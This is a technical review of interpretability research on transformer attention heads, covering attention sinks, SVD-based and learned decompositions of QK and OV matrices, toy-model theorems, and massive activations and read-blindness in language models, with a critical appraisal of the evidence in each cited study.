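The methods described so far look for what one head receives from particular earlier components. Franco and Crovella also found signals that many heads read, which they call control signals. These signals help explain attention sinks, in which a head puts most of its attention on a token such as the first one and so moves little useful information. They couldn't have found this in their 2024 study, which excluded attention to the first token.

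A control signal can enter on either side of the QK matrix. Franco and Crovella attribute attention sinks to control signals at the token receiving attention in GPT-2 on the indirect object task, and at the attending token in Gemma-2 2B. They describe this as a surprising degree of global coordination. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) adds that some of the singular vectors involved are nearly identical across several heads.

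A single direction in the residual stream can lead many heads to attend to the same token. This shared signal is low-rank, but it is closer to a broadcast than to a channel between two heads. The heads' matching weights would also raise the overlap between their subspaces, so high overlap could reflect a common mechanism for staying inactive rather than a task-specific message. Researchers who use overlap to find channels would need to account for such directions before treating each strongly overlapping pair of heads as a separate connection.

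### Sparsity grows during training

If a few directions account for each attention weight because the model has learned to use them, the pattern should be weak at the start of training and grow stronger. Franco and colleagues tested this on 130 checkpoints from throughout the training of Pythia-160M. They ran a prompt from the indirect object task and decomposed the relative attention of the heads that earlier research had linked to the task. Their paper also develops a toy model and theorems on why singular vectors might align with meaningful features.

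The measure of sparsity is the square of the terms' average size, divided by the average squared term. This ratio equals 1 when all terms are the same size and 1/*n* when only one of *n* terms isn't zero. For 5, 2, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.6, it is about 0.47, compared with 0.2 if only one term remained. In Pythia-160M, the average ratio fell during training, so the terms became sparser. By the end, 1 to 4 directions were typically enough to reach a head's full relative attention. The trend varied between heads, and some still used many directions. In GPT-2 small, most heads in the circuit also needed few directions on average over 128 prompts.

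To test whether a few large singular values caused the fall in the sparsity measure, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values the same. The fall disappeared, so the singular values alone don't explain it. It depended on how the singular vectors lined up with the token vectors.

The control is limited because rotating the singular vectors generally changes the QK matrix, so the rotated head may no longer attend to the original token. A stricter comparison would keep the matrix, and therefore the score, fixed and split the matrix into 64 pieces in some other way. The published rotation shows that the trained directions are special compared with random ones, but not that the SVD is the best way to find them.

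The sizes of the terms support the same conclusion as the rotation. The largest contributions often came from components with some of the smallest singular values, because each term also depends on the two token vectors. A component with singular value 1 contributes 25 if both vectors extend 5 units along its directions, while a component with singular value 4 contributes only 4 if both extend 1 unit. Merullo and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in the OV matrices of the inhibition heads, so a component's singular value doesn't reliably show whether a head uses it.

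### Heads as gated channels

Sparse attention decomposition explains why a head attends to a token, but the head must also read something from that token to pass on. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang et al., 2026) combines the two steps by describing a head as a gated channel. The gate opens only when the receiving token's stream aligns with a query-side direction of the QK matrix and the sending token's stream aligns with the paired key-side direction. The sending token's stream must also align with an input direction of the OV matrix for information to pass through. The corresponding output direction determines where that information goes in the receiving token's stream.

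A single attention weight scales every component of a head's OV matrix equally. A QK component that responds to dates therefore can't select only the OV components that move dates. If the head attends to a place name instead, it moves whatever its OV matrix reads from that token. Researchers who find a meaningful QK direction still have to check separately what the head moves when that direction is active.

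Cho and colleagues tested ten models, from BERT-Base to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, including Llama, Qwen and Granite models. Most of their evidence is correlational. They collected about 800 words in 16 categories and inserted each into 150 questions, such as whether the word is male or female. They measured a word's information by how far the model's answers for it differed from the average over all the words. Famous names and other specific or rare words tended to score highly.

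They then placed each word in 128 sentence templates and compared its vectors across sentences. The vectors of less informative words changed more with context, which suggests that these words absorb more from the words around them. Next, they measured how strongly each word's vector lined up with the top three singular directions of every head. The vectors of more informative words lined up more strongly, especially with the key-side directions and the OV input directions, as we would expect if attention heads copy from these words to less informative ones.

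These correlations don't show that the singular directions cause the flow of information. More informative words might line up with a head's directions for another reason, such as being rarer or having longer vectors. Using the top three directions is also questionable, since the largest contributions in Pythia-160M often came from small singular values. Their QK matrices, like Lee's, also leave out the rotation in the Llama and Qwen models.

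The causal evidence is narrower. In one experiment, Cho and colleagues ran Llama 3.2-1B on word pairs such as "Newton" and "he" and saved the second word's vector. They then substituted it for that word's usual vector in other prompts and measured how much the answers changed. The answers changed more for matched pairs, such as a male name with "he", than for mismatched ones. This shows that the information a word's vector takes from its context affects later answers. Because the experiment replaces the whole vector, it doesn't identify which head or direction is responsible.

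A second experiment tests a single QK component. In layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, head 25 attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". An automated method described one component's query side as festivals and its key side as months, holidays and seasonal events. Cho and colleagues set that component's strength to zero, and the attention between the two words weakened as predicted. They don't treat the descriptions as evidence, because automated methods can also produce plausible descriptions of random directions. The deletion shows that the component contributes to this attention pattern in a billion-parameter model. But the experiment measures the head's attention, not the model's answer, so it is a much weaker test than the interventions on GPT-2 small, and the ten-model comparison doesn't compensate for that weakness.

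## Are the singular vectors of single heads the right units?

Most of the evidence so far comes from splitting a head's QK or OV matrix with the SVD. This is convenient, but a matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and the SVD is the one whose input directions are all perpendicular to each other and whose output directions are too. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly reward a model for using those pieces. If a head's signals don't line up with its singular vectors, the SVD could split one signal over several components or mix two signals in one component.

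Franco and colleagues argue in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that heads' singular vectors often line up with features. They use "feature" to mean a property of a token, such as being a name, that the model represents with a fixed vector. A token's stream is then the sum of its features' vectors.

### A toy model with visible features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues built a small network whose features they could observe. To make a token, the network switches each feature on with some probability, gives it a random strength between 0 and 1, and adds up the feature vectors, each multiplied by its strength. One part of the training loss measures how well the network recovers the strengths from this sum. The other part trains an attention head that compares one query token with several key tokens.

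The researchers choose in advance which pairs of features the head should respond to, and give each pair a target. If the query has one feature of the pair and a key has the other, that key's score should rise by the target multiplied by the strengths of the two features. The head learns its QK matrix by matching the attention weights that these scores would produce, using a loss that has no term for singular vectors. The feature vectors also change during training.

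Without an attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed 10 opposed pairs, one per dimension. The researchers then added a head that should attend when the query has feature 0 and the key has feature 1. After training, its QK matrix had one large singular value, whose query-side singular vector lay along feature 0 and whose key-side singular vector lay along feature 1. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, all 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors, and pairs with higher targets got larger singular values.

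The alignment held when the number of features, the head's dimension, the number of keys and the weight of the attention loss were changed. It failed when each feature was present less than about 4% of the time, because the pairs then occurred too rarely for the head to learn them. When the tokens contained a single pair of interest, one component accounted for nearly all of the relative attention, and when they contained none, the contributions were spread across components.

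### What the theorem proves

The first theorem in the paper covers a head with one pair of interest, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key. Let the columns of X be all the query features and the columns of Y all the key features. The QK matrix that minimizes the loss is

Ω = α [(XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁] [(YYᵀ)⁻¹y₁]ᵀ

where α is a positive constant. This is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and its singular vectors point along (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁ and (YYᵀ)⁻¹y₁. These are the covariance-whitened features. XXᵀ describes how the query features are spread over the dimensions, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for their overlap.

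For example, suppose the query features are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the head should respond only to the first. If it read along (1, 0), the second feature would also produce a response of 0.8. The whitened direction, (1, −4/3), gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The best direction for detecting a feature can therefore differ from the one that represents it. If an earlier head wrote (1, 0) and a later head read (1, −4/3), the composition score between the two pieces would be only 0.6, the cosine between these directions, even though the later head detects the signal perfectly.

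If the features are spread evenly over all dimensions, XXᵀ and YYᵀ are multiples of the identity matrix. Whitening then changes only the length of a feature, and the singular vectors align exactly with x₁ and y₁.

The proof is narrower than this summary suggests. With more features than dimensions, a QK matrix generally can't give one pair a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0. The proof therefore uses a "teacher" head whose matrix is the rank-one product above, which is the least-squares approximation to those scores, up to scale. It then shows that a head trained to reproduce the teacher's attention weights must learn the same matrix. But the rank-one form and the whitening come from the choice of teacher. The toy experiments use the original targets, so they are better evidence that training produces these properties.

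### Why the features become perpendicular

With several pairs of interest, the features must also be nearly perpendicular to one another to align with the singular vectors, which are themselves perpendicular. This happened in the toy model, where features 0 and 1 became perpendicular to all the others after the researchers added the head for them. The remaining 18 features shared the other 8 dimensions.

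Franco and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, since overlapping features are harder to recover from a sum. They also analyze a case with two features on each side, where the QK matrix is fixed, the first pair is already aligned, and a penalty is added on the squared overlap between the two key features. They prove that the best solution is then perpendicular whenever some perpendicular arrangement also minimizes the attention loss, which is close to what we would expect given the explicit penalty on overlap.

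The same loss produced opposed pairs when there was no head, so reconstruction can't be the whole explanation. The head probably discourages such pairs, because if feature 0 had an opposite partner, a token with both features could have almost nothing along that direction, and the head would fail to detect feature 0.

The features and the head also adjusted to each other during training. In a run with four pairs, the first query-side singular vector aligned with its feature around step 1,500, while the feature barely moved. The second singular vector shifted until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly changed direction. In a language model, many heads and feed-forward blocks use the same features, so a feature may adjust less to any one head. The toy model has only one head, so it doesn't test this.

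### Uneven features

The features of GPT-2 small seem to be spread very unevenly. Franco and colleagues estimated them with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to express stream vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They treated the 24,576 dictionary directions for each layer as features. An even spread would give every direction in the stream the same share of the features' total squared length. The most crowded direction had roughly 11 to 56 times that share, depending on the layer.

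A second theorem bounds how far the singular vectors can be from the features when the spread is slightly uneven. If the query and key features are equally uneven, the bound becomes uninformative once a direction has about 11% more than its even share, so it doesn't constrain the singular vectors in GPT-2.

The researchers therefore tested uneven features by experiment. They took 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretched them along one random direction by up to roughly the amount seen in GPT-2, and trained only the head. The average cosine between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75.

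This result is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random direction in 10 dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.61 with the closest of 10 perpendicular directions. The eight features of interest were also exactly perpendicular before the stretching. So the experiment shows that singular vectors can stay partly aligned with features under one strong distortion, but not that they stay aligned under the full geometry of GPT-2's features. Multiplying the query-side singular vectors by XXᵀ, which undoes the whitening, brought them significantly closer to the features. In a real model, this correction would require an estimate of how the features are spread.

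Rotary embeddings didn't prevent alignment either. When the toy model used them, the singular vectors of the QK matrix at zero distance aligned with three pairs whose targets didn't depend on distance and with a fourth whose target did. The head mostly read the first three through slowly rotating coordinates, so their scores changed little with distance.

### Masks over singular directions

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested how many singular components GPT-2 small needs for a task. They used the SVD to split the QK and OV matrices of every head and both matrices of every feed-forward block, and gave each component a mask, a number between 0 and 1. They trained only the masks, with a loss that combined the difference between the masked and original models' predictions with the sum of all the masks, so it favoured using fewer components.

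Lowering the mask on a QK component weakens that component. For the other matrices, lowering the mask replaces part of the component's input with its input on a corrupted prompt, such as a similar sentence with a different correct answer. The component still produces realistic output, but without the information needed for the task.

The table gives the results for three tasks. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and is 0 when they are identical.

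| Task | Components removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, masked | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 77% | 75% | 86% |
| Greater than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | not applicable | 33% |

The learned selections reproduced the model's predictions much better than selections of the strongest components or of random ones. The greater-than result is weak, though, since the masked model's prediction matched the original model's only a third of the time. This match rate may understate how well the masked model does the task, because many numbers can be correct. The matrices have about 37,000 components in total, so removing 91.3% of them for the indirect object task would still leave roughly 3,200.

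Ahmad and colleagues found QK components with different roles within mover head 9.6. The seventh-strongest separates names (average value 3.5) from action words such as "went" and "gave" (average value −4.4). The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. The strongest responds to the first token 20 to 25 times as much as to later ones. The strongest component of head 10.0 does the same, which is consistent with the shared control signals behind attention sinks.

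They also found OV components that favour "he" or "she". When they replaced these components' values with the average for the opposite gender and amplified them, the model switched pronouns in nearly every case. One test multiplied the components' strength by 20, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on them at their ordinary strength.

These results support dividing a head into smaller parts, but they don't show that the SVD is the best way to divide it. The masks could only select from the singular components, and the comparisons were with other such selections. Splitting the same matrices differently might have worked better. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that fixed singular directions restrict the search, and that they have no formal justification for treating each one as a separate function.

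### When the SVD gives the wrong pieces

The simplest problem is that a head's signals may not be perpendicular. In superposition, a model has more features than dimensions, so some features must overlap. Suppose a QK matrix is the sum of two equally strong pieces that read (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) from the query and two perpendicular directions from the key. The SVD recovers neither piece. Its first component, with strength 1.34, reads the sum of the two query directions and so responds to both signals. Its second, with strength 0.45, reads their difference. If a researcher deleted the second component as unimportant, the head could no longer distinguish the two signals.

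Franco and colleagues reply that training makes the features of interest perpendicular. This is plausible for one head, but the heads of GPT-2 small together have far more dimensions than the residual stream. If each head uses all of its dimensions for features that no other head uses, those features can't all be perpendicular.

Another problem is that the singular vectors are poorly determined when components have similar strengths. If two singular values are equal, the SVD isn't unique, because turning both pairs of directions by the same angle gives the same matrix. If they are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can turn the singular vectors a long way. For example, replacing both zeros with 0.02 in the matrix with rows (1.02, 0) and (0, 1) turns its singular vectors by about 32°. If the first entry were 4 instead of 1.02, the same change would turn them by less than half a degree.

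A head with 64 components has 64 singular values between zero and the largest, so neighbouring values differ on average by at most 1.6% of the largest. Small chance differences in training could therefore change many individual singular vectors, even where the subspace that a group of them spans is stable. The toy experiments largely avoid this problem because the researchers spaced out the targets, using 24, 21, 18 and 15 in the standard set-up. Repeating the experiments with equal targets would show whether anything besides strength determines the directions.

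A head may also have more pairs of interest than dimensions. Franco and colleagues tested this with a five-dimensional head and up to 10 pairs. The pairs with the highest targets each still had their own singular component, but all the remaining pairs shared the weakest one. The head couldn't distinguish the pairs that shared a component, and could respond to a query feature from one pair combined with a key feature from another. The same happened with a 10-dimensional head and up to 20 pairs.

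The researchers describe this study as preliminary and note that most singular vectors still match a single feature. But if real heads behave the same way, their weakest components are the most likely to mix features. Weak components can't be ignored, because they often made the largest contributions to attention in Pythia-160M.

### Pieces chosen by ablation

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) presents adversarial parameter decomposition, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a small remainder. The method learns the pieces by training and, unlike singular value decomposition, doesn't require them to be perpendicular. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

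A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training loss penalizes both the number of important pieces at each token and any change in the model's predictions when the method removes unimportant ones. Removing any combination of unimportant pieces, fully or partly, should leave the predictions unchanged. Since there are too many combinations to test them all, the method tries random ones and searches for those that change the predictions most.

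Testing combinations makes the method less likely to produce the kind of cancelling pieces that Makelov and colleagues had warned about, because two such pieces both count as important if removing either one changes the answer.

Learned masks don't usually meet this standard. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the masks in earlier studies of whole weights and model parts would pass an adversarial removal test, because those methods train and use one set of masks instead of testing many combinations. The same concern applies to masks over singular components.

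They applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, rotary embeddings, and six heads of 128 dimensions in each layer. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were ever important, with an average of 205 per token. In separate runs with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use, counted differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. So the method doesn't keep splitting the weights into more pieces when more are available.

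The attention matrices needed surprisingly few pieces. In layer 1, the most closely studied layer, the query matrix for all six heads had 15 pieces in use and the key matrix had 48, though each could have rank 768. The value matrix had 226 and the output matrix had 97. By this count, determining where to attend, which the query and key matrices do, takes fewer pieces than moving information, which the value and output matrices do.

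The counts are only as reliable as the decomposition, which is imperfect. When the model used only the pieces rated above zero at each token, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss the original model had reached after 12% of its training. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging combinations for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, because a search can combine many tiny, normally irrelevant effects into a large one, but the researchers don't know how much robustness is enough.

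### Pieces that span several heads

The method splits the matrices of a whole layer rather than those of each head, so one piece can affect several heads. A query piece reads one direction from the residual stream and writes a vector into each head's query. In layer 1, no query or key piece was confined to a single head, which Bushnaq and colleagues call weak evidence that the heads share computations. But the method may favour shared pieces, because one piece that serves six heads adds less to the loss than six separate pieces that read the same direction.

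The pieces don't come in fixed pairs, either. Each query direction in an SVD goes with one key direction, but here any query piece can interact with any key piece. The score between tokens *i* and *j* in one head, before scaling, is

score = Σ (a · xᵢ)(pᵀRq)(b · xⱼ)

summed over all combinations of a query piece and a key piece. The two pieces read directions a and b from the stream and write p and q into the head's query and key, and R is the rotation for the distance between the tokens.

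For example, one query piece in layer 1 is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts strongly with two key pieces, one for "it" and another mainly for "there", but also for "here" and "it". These interactions are strongest in head 3 and weaker in head 5. If this query piece were the only one in head 3, the SVD at any given distance would merge the two key pieces into one direction without changing the scores. Keeping them separate is useful only if other query pieces combine them differently, or if the model needs them on different tokens.

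### Previous-token attention

The most detailed example of a computation shared between heads is previous-token attention. Head 1 in layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend to that token substantially. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this attention to query piece 316 and key piece 329. These pieces are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively, so they can't be detecting particular words.

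The two pieces interact most strongly when tokens are close together, and their interaction becomes weak or negative further apart, in head 1 and in other heads. Rotary embeddings allow a single pair of pieces to behave this way. Each head has 64 pairs of coordinates that rotate at different rates, and their contributions can add up at short distances and cancel at longer ones.

Removing query piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference to the average. This is good evidence that one piece controls where several heads attend, but the test doesn't measure the effect on the model's predictions. The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and newlines, and together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text.

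Heads that attend to the same token could move the same information from it or different information. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which the residual stream varies. They left out head 4, which contributes little to previous-token attention, and used random matrices with the same weighting as a baseline.

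The reading subspaces of the other five heads overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less, and their writing subspaces about as much or slightly more. The researchers describe these effects as very weak. The overlap also varied between pairs of heads. Head 1 read from subspaces that overlapped with those of heads 0 and 2 at about the random level, but much less with those of the other heads. For attention to punctuation and other boundaries, the heads again read from dissimilar subspaces and wrote to subspaces that were somewhat more similar than chance would predict.

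One possible explanation is that the heads divide up the previous token's information. Each can read 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so six heads that read separate subspaces could cover the whole stream. This would fit the idea that the previous-token channel in GPT-2 small is broad, although a narrow signal determines where to attend. But we would also expect overlap near the random level from unrelated heads, so the data don't establish that these heads divide up the information.

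### How to choose between them

We can't tell from the published results which pieces are better, because the two approaches were tested on different models and with different tests. A fair comparison would apply the adversarial test to singular components. Researchers could take the 67-million-parameter model, fix the pieces to the singular components of each head's query, key, value and output matrices, and train only the network that estimates importance. They could then count how many pieces per token are needed, on average, for the same prediction loss and robustness.

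If the count were close to that of the learned pieces, the SVD would be the better choice because it requires no training. If it were much higher, there would be two possible explanations, because the learned pieces, unlike the singular vectors of single heads, needn't be perpendicular and can span several heads. A third decomposition, with learned pieces that each stay within one head, would separate these explanations.

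A simpler experiment would test whether near-equal singular values are a problem. Researchers could group components with nearly equal singular values and, within each group, apply the same rotation to the left and right singular vectors. This would barely change the QK matrix, so the head would attend to almost the same tokens, unlike in the random rotation of Pythia-160M's singular vectors. If attention then depended on many more components, the original singular vectors would be special. If the number stayed the same, only the subspace spanned by each group would matter.

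The indirect object task offers a more specific test. The inhibition components 8.6.2 and 8.10.1 in GPT-2 small belong to two heads in the same layer, and researchers have already applied an earlier version of the Goodfire method to one layer of this model. If the two components are part of one mechanism, the method should find a single output piece that spans both heads. To check that the method hasn't merged two independent signals, researchers could remove the piece from each head separately and see whether the importance estimates still hold.

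## Are some directions written but never read?

If a head writes along a direction that no later component reads, its signal stays in the residual stream but has no effect. In GPT-2 small, each head's value matrix does not read at least 704 of the 768 dimensions. But the model as a whole reads far more than any one head does, so it is more useful to ask how weakly later components read a given direction than whether they read it at all.

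### What a whole model can read

A direction escapes two heads only if it is perpendicular to all 128 rows of their value matrices, which normally leaves 640 dimensions. Each further head normally removes another 64, so the 12 heads of a single layer leave none. The layer's feed-forward block multiplies the stream by another 3,072 rows, four times as many as it would need to cover every dimension. An exactly unread direction would have to be perpendicular to all these rows in every remaining layer, and to the rows of the final matrix that computes the logits. (Inside a feed-forward block, exact null spaces are unavoidable, which is why dormant pathways are a problem for patching there.)

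GPT-2 has one direction that is written but never read. Its layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean before any component reads it, so adding the same number to all 768 coordinates changes nothing later in the model. The Llama and Qwen models don't have this unread direction because they use RMSNorm, a simpler version that divides by the vector's root mean square without subtracting the mean.

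Individual pairs of heads seem to avoid each other. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed composition scores for all pairs of heads in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, and compared them with the exact level expected for randomly rotated heads. Between 70% and 89% of the pairs were far from that level, some above it and some below. A score below it means that the earlier head writes mostly in directions that the later head reads weakly. In the Pythia models, the strongest couplings appeared within the first thousand training steps, and the avoidance developed later. We would expect this avoidance if heads use separate channels, but many other heads may still read a direction that one head avoids.

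### Why an unread coordinate still has an effect

Because of normalization, a direction can affect later components even if no later matrix reads it. Suppose a 768-dimensional stream has 767 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100. RMSNorm divides the vector by about 3.7, so later components would receive the other 767 coordinates at about a quarter of their usual strength, even if every later matrix had zero weight on the large one.

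*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves an upper limit on how much RMSNorm can amplify the gradient, the training signal that passes back to earlier layers. The limit falls as RMSNorm's input vector gets longer. A coordinate that no weights read can add to that length, so it can affect how a model learns as well as what it computes.

### Massive activations and read-blindness

Real models contain coordinates like this. Massive activations are values in the residual stream orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They occur in the same few coordinates, mostly at the first token of a text or at delimiters. Training must single out these coordinates, because the architecture doesn't. Once they appear, massive activations persist through most of the later layers, although any of those layers could subtract them.

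In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) propose that later layers hardly read massive activations and therefore don't subtract them. They trained four models from scratch on 5 billion tokens, with one random seed. Three follow the Llama design, with 135 million, 1.28 billion and 2.56 billion parameters, and one follows the Qwen3 design, with 1.7 billion. Each had between 5 and 10 massive coordinates. The largest value was 280 in the smallest model and between 2,230 and 3,920 in the others.

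By the paper's rule, a coordinate is massive if it ever exceeds five times the median size of the coordinates in the same vector. Taken literally, this would include far more than 10 coordinates, since ordinary variation would push most coordinates past the threshold at some token. The rule was probably applied to averages over tokens.

They measured how strongly a matrix A reads coordinate *k* with a score for read-blindness:

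read-blindness = 1 / (1 + r), where r = d·Gₖₖ / tr(G) and G = AᵀA

Gₖₖ is the sum of the squared weights that multiply coordinate *k*, d is the stream's dimension, and tr(G)/d is the average of Gₖₖ over all coordinates. So r measures Gₖₖ relative to this average. The score is 0.5 for a coordinate with an average sum and approaches 1 as the sum approaches zero.

The researchers took each coordinate's highest score in any layer. The table gives the median of these scores over the massive coordinates, followed by the corresponding share of the average squared weight. The last column gives the range across models of a separation measure that is 1 if every massive coordinate scores higher than every other coordinate, 0 if neither group tends to score higher, and −1 if every massive coordinate scores lower.

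| Matrix | Llama 135M | Llama 1.28B | Llama 2.56B | Qwen3 1.7B | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.70 (43%) | 0.75 (33%) | 0.78 (28%) | 0.76 (32%) | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Query | 0.63 (59%) | 0.65 (54%) | 0.64 (56%) | 0.66 (52%) | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Key | 0.56 (79%) | 0.55 (82%) | 0.53 (89%) | 0.59 (69%) | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| Feed-forward input | 0.66 (52%) | 0.63 (59%) | 0.59 (69%) | 0.62 (61%) | 0.99 to 1.00 |
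| Attention output | 0.51 (96%) | 0.51 (96%) | 0.49 (104%) | 0.51 (96%) | −0.82 to −0.15 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.49 (104%) | 0.49 (104%) | 0.49 (104%) | 0.49 (104%) | −0.88 to −0.46 |

In all four models, the value, query and feed-forward input matrices have much weaker weights on the massive coordinates, which almost perfectly separates these coordinates from the rest. The output matrices don't have this weakness. On held-out text, attention and feed-forward blocks both added larger updates to the massive coordinates than to others. In the 1.28B model, these updates tended to have the same sign as the coordinate's current value, so they reinforced it.

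The separation is very consistent, but the blindness is moderate. A score of 0.75 means that the value matrix puts a third of the average squared weight on the coordinate, so the weights are about 58% of their typical size. That score is from the most blind layer, and the other layers read the coordinate more strongly. If a coordinate is 100 times as large as the others, a matrix with 58% of the usual weight still responds to it 58 times as strongly as to an ordinary coordinate. Normalization does not remove the massive coordinates before the matrices read them, since their mean squared value at the input was still larger than that of the others. They are therefore better described as weakly read for their size than as never read.

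The weak result for keys makes sense if the massive coordinates help later heads find the first token. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalization makes attention sinks possible by turning a token with massive activations into a nearly constant vector with only a few large coordinates. A head that uses such a token as a sink has to identify it through its keys but should move little information from it. So we would expect the head's key matrix to read the massive coordinates and its value matrix to read them weakly. The four most extreme coordinates in the 1.28B model fit this explanation. Their median score was 0.86 for values, or a sixth of the average squared weight, and 0.52 for keys, which is no higher than for other coordinates.

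The evidence on keys is mixed. By a second measure, the massive coordinates lie more than others in the directions that key matrices read most weakly, with separations from 0.84 to 1.00. But the measure's published values don't match its definition. The paper reports 0.50 for a value matrix whose singular values are all equal, while the definition would give 0 because such a matrix has no weakly read directions. The researchers may have rescaled the values, which wouldn't change the rankings.

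### What came first in training

Weak reading can't explain why the values become large. According to Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* attributes their size to early feed-forward blocks that act as amplifiers. In these models, a feed-forward block multiplies two sets of readings, so its output grows roughly with the square of its input. For the massive coordinates, a single input direction dominates this output. That direction need not be the massive coordinate, so the block can write a huge value to a coordinate that it barely reads.

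Mukhopadhyay and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from the training of the 1.28B model to see which property appeared first. Read-blindness in the feed-forward inputs separated the coordinates that would later become massive from the others after 2,300 of the 20,000 steps, while amplifier strength did so only after 4,500. They acknowledge that this order doesn't show that one caused the other. Both are properties of the weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether the coordinates were already unusually large at step 2,300. If they were, the read weights may have shrunk in response.

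The paper also argues that training actively maintains the blindness, because the loss is more sensitive to the value and feed-forward input weights on massive coordinates than to those on other coordinates. But we would expect this for any large input, because changing a weight that multiplies 100 alters the output 100 times as much as making the same change to a weight that multiplies 1. The paper's simulation of one further training step is more direct evidence. It predicted that the massive activations would grow in every layer, mostly because of momentum the optimizer had accumulated from earlier steps.

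### Forcing the model to read them

If massive activations persist because later layers don't read them, they should disappear when those layers are forced to read them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested this by retraining the 1.28B model in three ways. In the first, they fixed each layer's value matrix as a random orthogonal matrix, which reads every direction equally. In the second, they trained the value matrix but constrained it to stay orthogonal. In the third, they fixed the two feed-forward input matrices instead.

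| | Original | Value fixed | Value orthogonal | Feed-forward input fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massive coordinates | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Largest activation | 2,270 | 2,080 | 2,120 | 681 |
| Perplexity | 14.21 | 14.67 | 14.24 | 13.67 |
| Read-blindness, value | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Read-blindness, query | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Read-blindness, key | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
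| Read-blindness, feed-forward input | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Massive activations survived in every variant. Making the value matrices read them reduced the largest one by less than a tenth, so they can form even when those matrices read them. Fixing the feed-forward inputs reduced it by 70%, but part of this may have come from having fewer trainable weights. Perplexity also improved in that variant, which is surprising given the fewer trainable weights and suggests that the original training was far from optimal.

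The scores mostly don't support the researchers' conclusion that the model compensates by moving the blindness to other matrices. When the value matrices were orthogonal, the query, key and feed-forward scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. Only the keys became clearly more blind, and only when the feed-forward inputs were fixed. The other matrices were already blind in the original model and stayed that way. No variant removed the blindness from all the reading matrices at once, so massive activations may still need it in at least one of them.

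Later layers may also leave massive activations alone because the model depends on them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes earlier research in which they acted as constant biases and didn't form in models that had explicit bias parameters for that purpose. If so, a layer that subtracted them would remove something useful. But later layers can evidently reduce them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that massive activations appear only in intermediate layers, so the last layers must remove them. And in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), removing the feed-forward block left large values that appeared in the intermediate layers but faded in deeper ones, so some later component must have been able to respond to them.

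### Ignored by the readout but read by later heads

Whether a direction counts as unread also depends on which component we consider. The unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, responds strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, which neuroscientists would call output-null. But a token's stream also supplies keys and values to heads at later tokens. The information that "Mr" came before "Dursley" may do little to predict the word after "Dursley", but an induction head uses it to predict "Dursley" when "Mr" appears again.

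In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) showed how training can produce features that don't help predict the next token. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences whose first half was random and whose second half contained the tokens that had most often followed the token "A". In the first half, knowing that the previous token was "A" can't improve the next prediction, but the model needs this information to predict the second half. When they prevented prediction errors at later tokens from influencing what the model stored at earlier ones, the model could not learn the task. Because a model applies the same weights at every position, a feature that helps at one token can also appear at others where it is useless.

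Researchers have applied the SVD to the unembedding of larger models to find directions that the readout ignores. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values the dark subspace. In LLaMA-2 13B this is 256 of the stream's 5,120 dimensions. Some heads and feed-forward blocks have output weights that favour this subspace, perhaps to discard useless output. Not everything written there seems to be useless, though, because filtering the dark directions out of the layer-3 feed-forward block's output greatly worsened the model's predictions.

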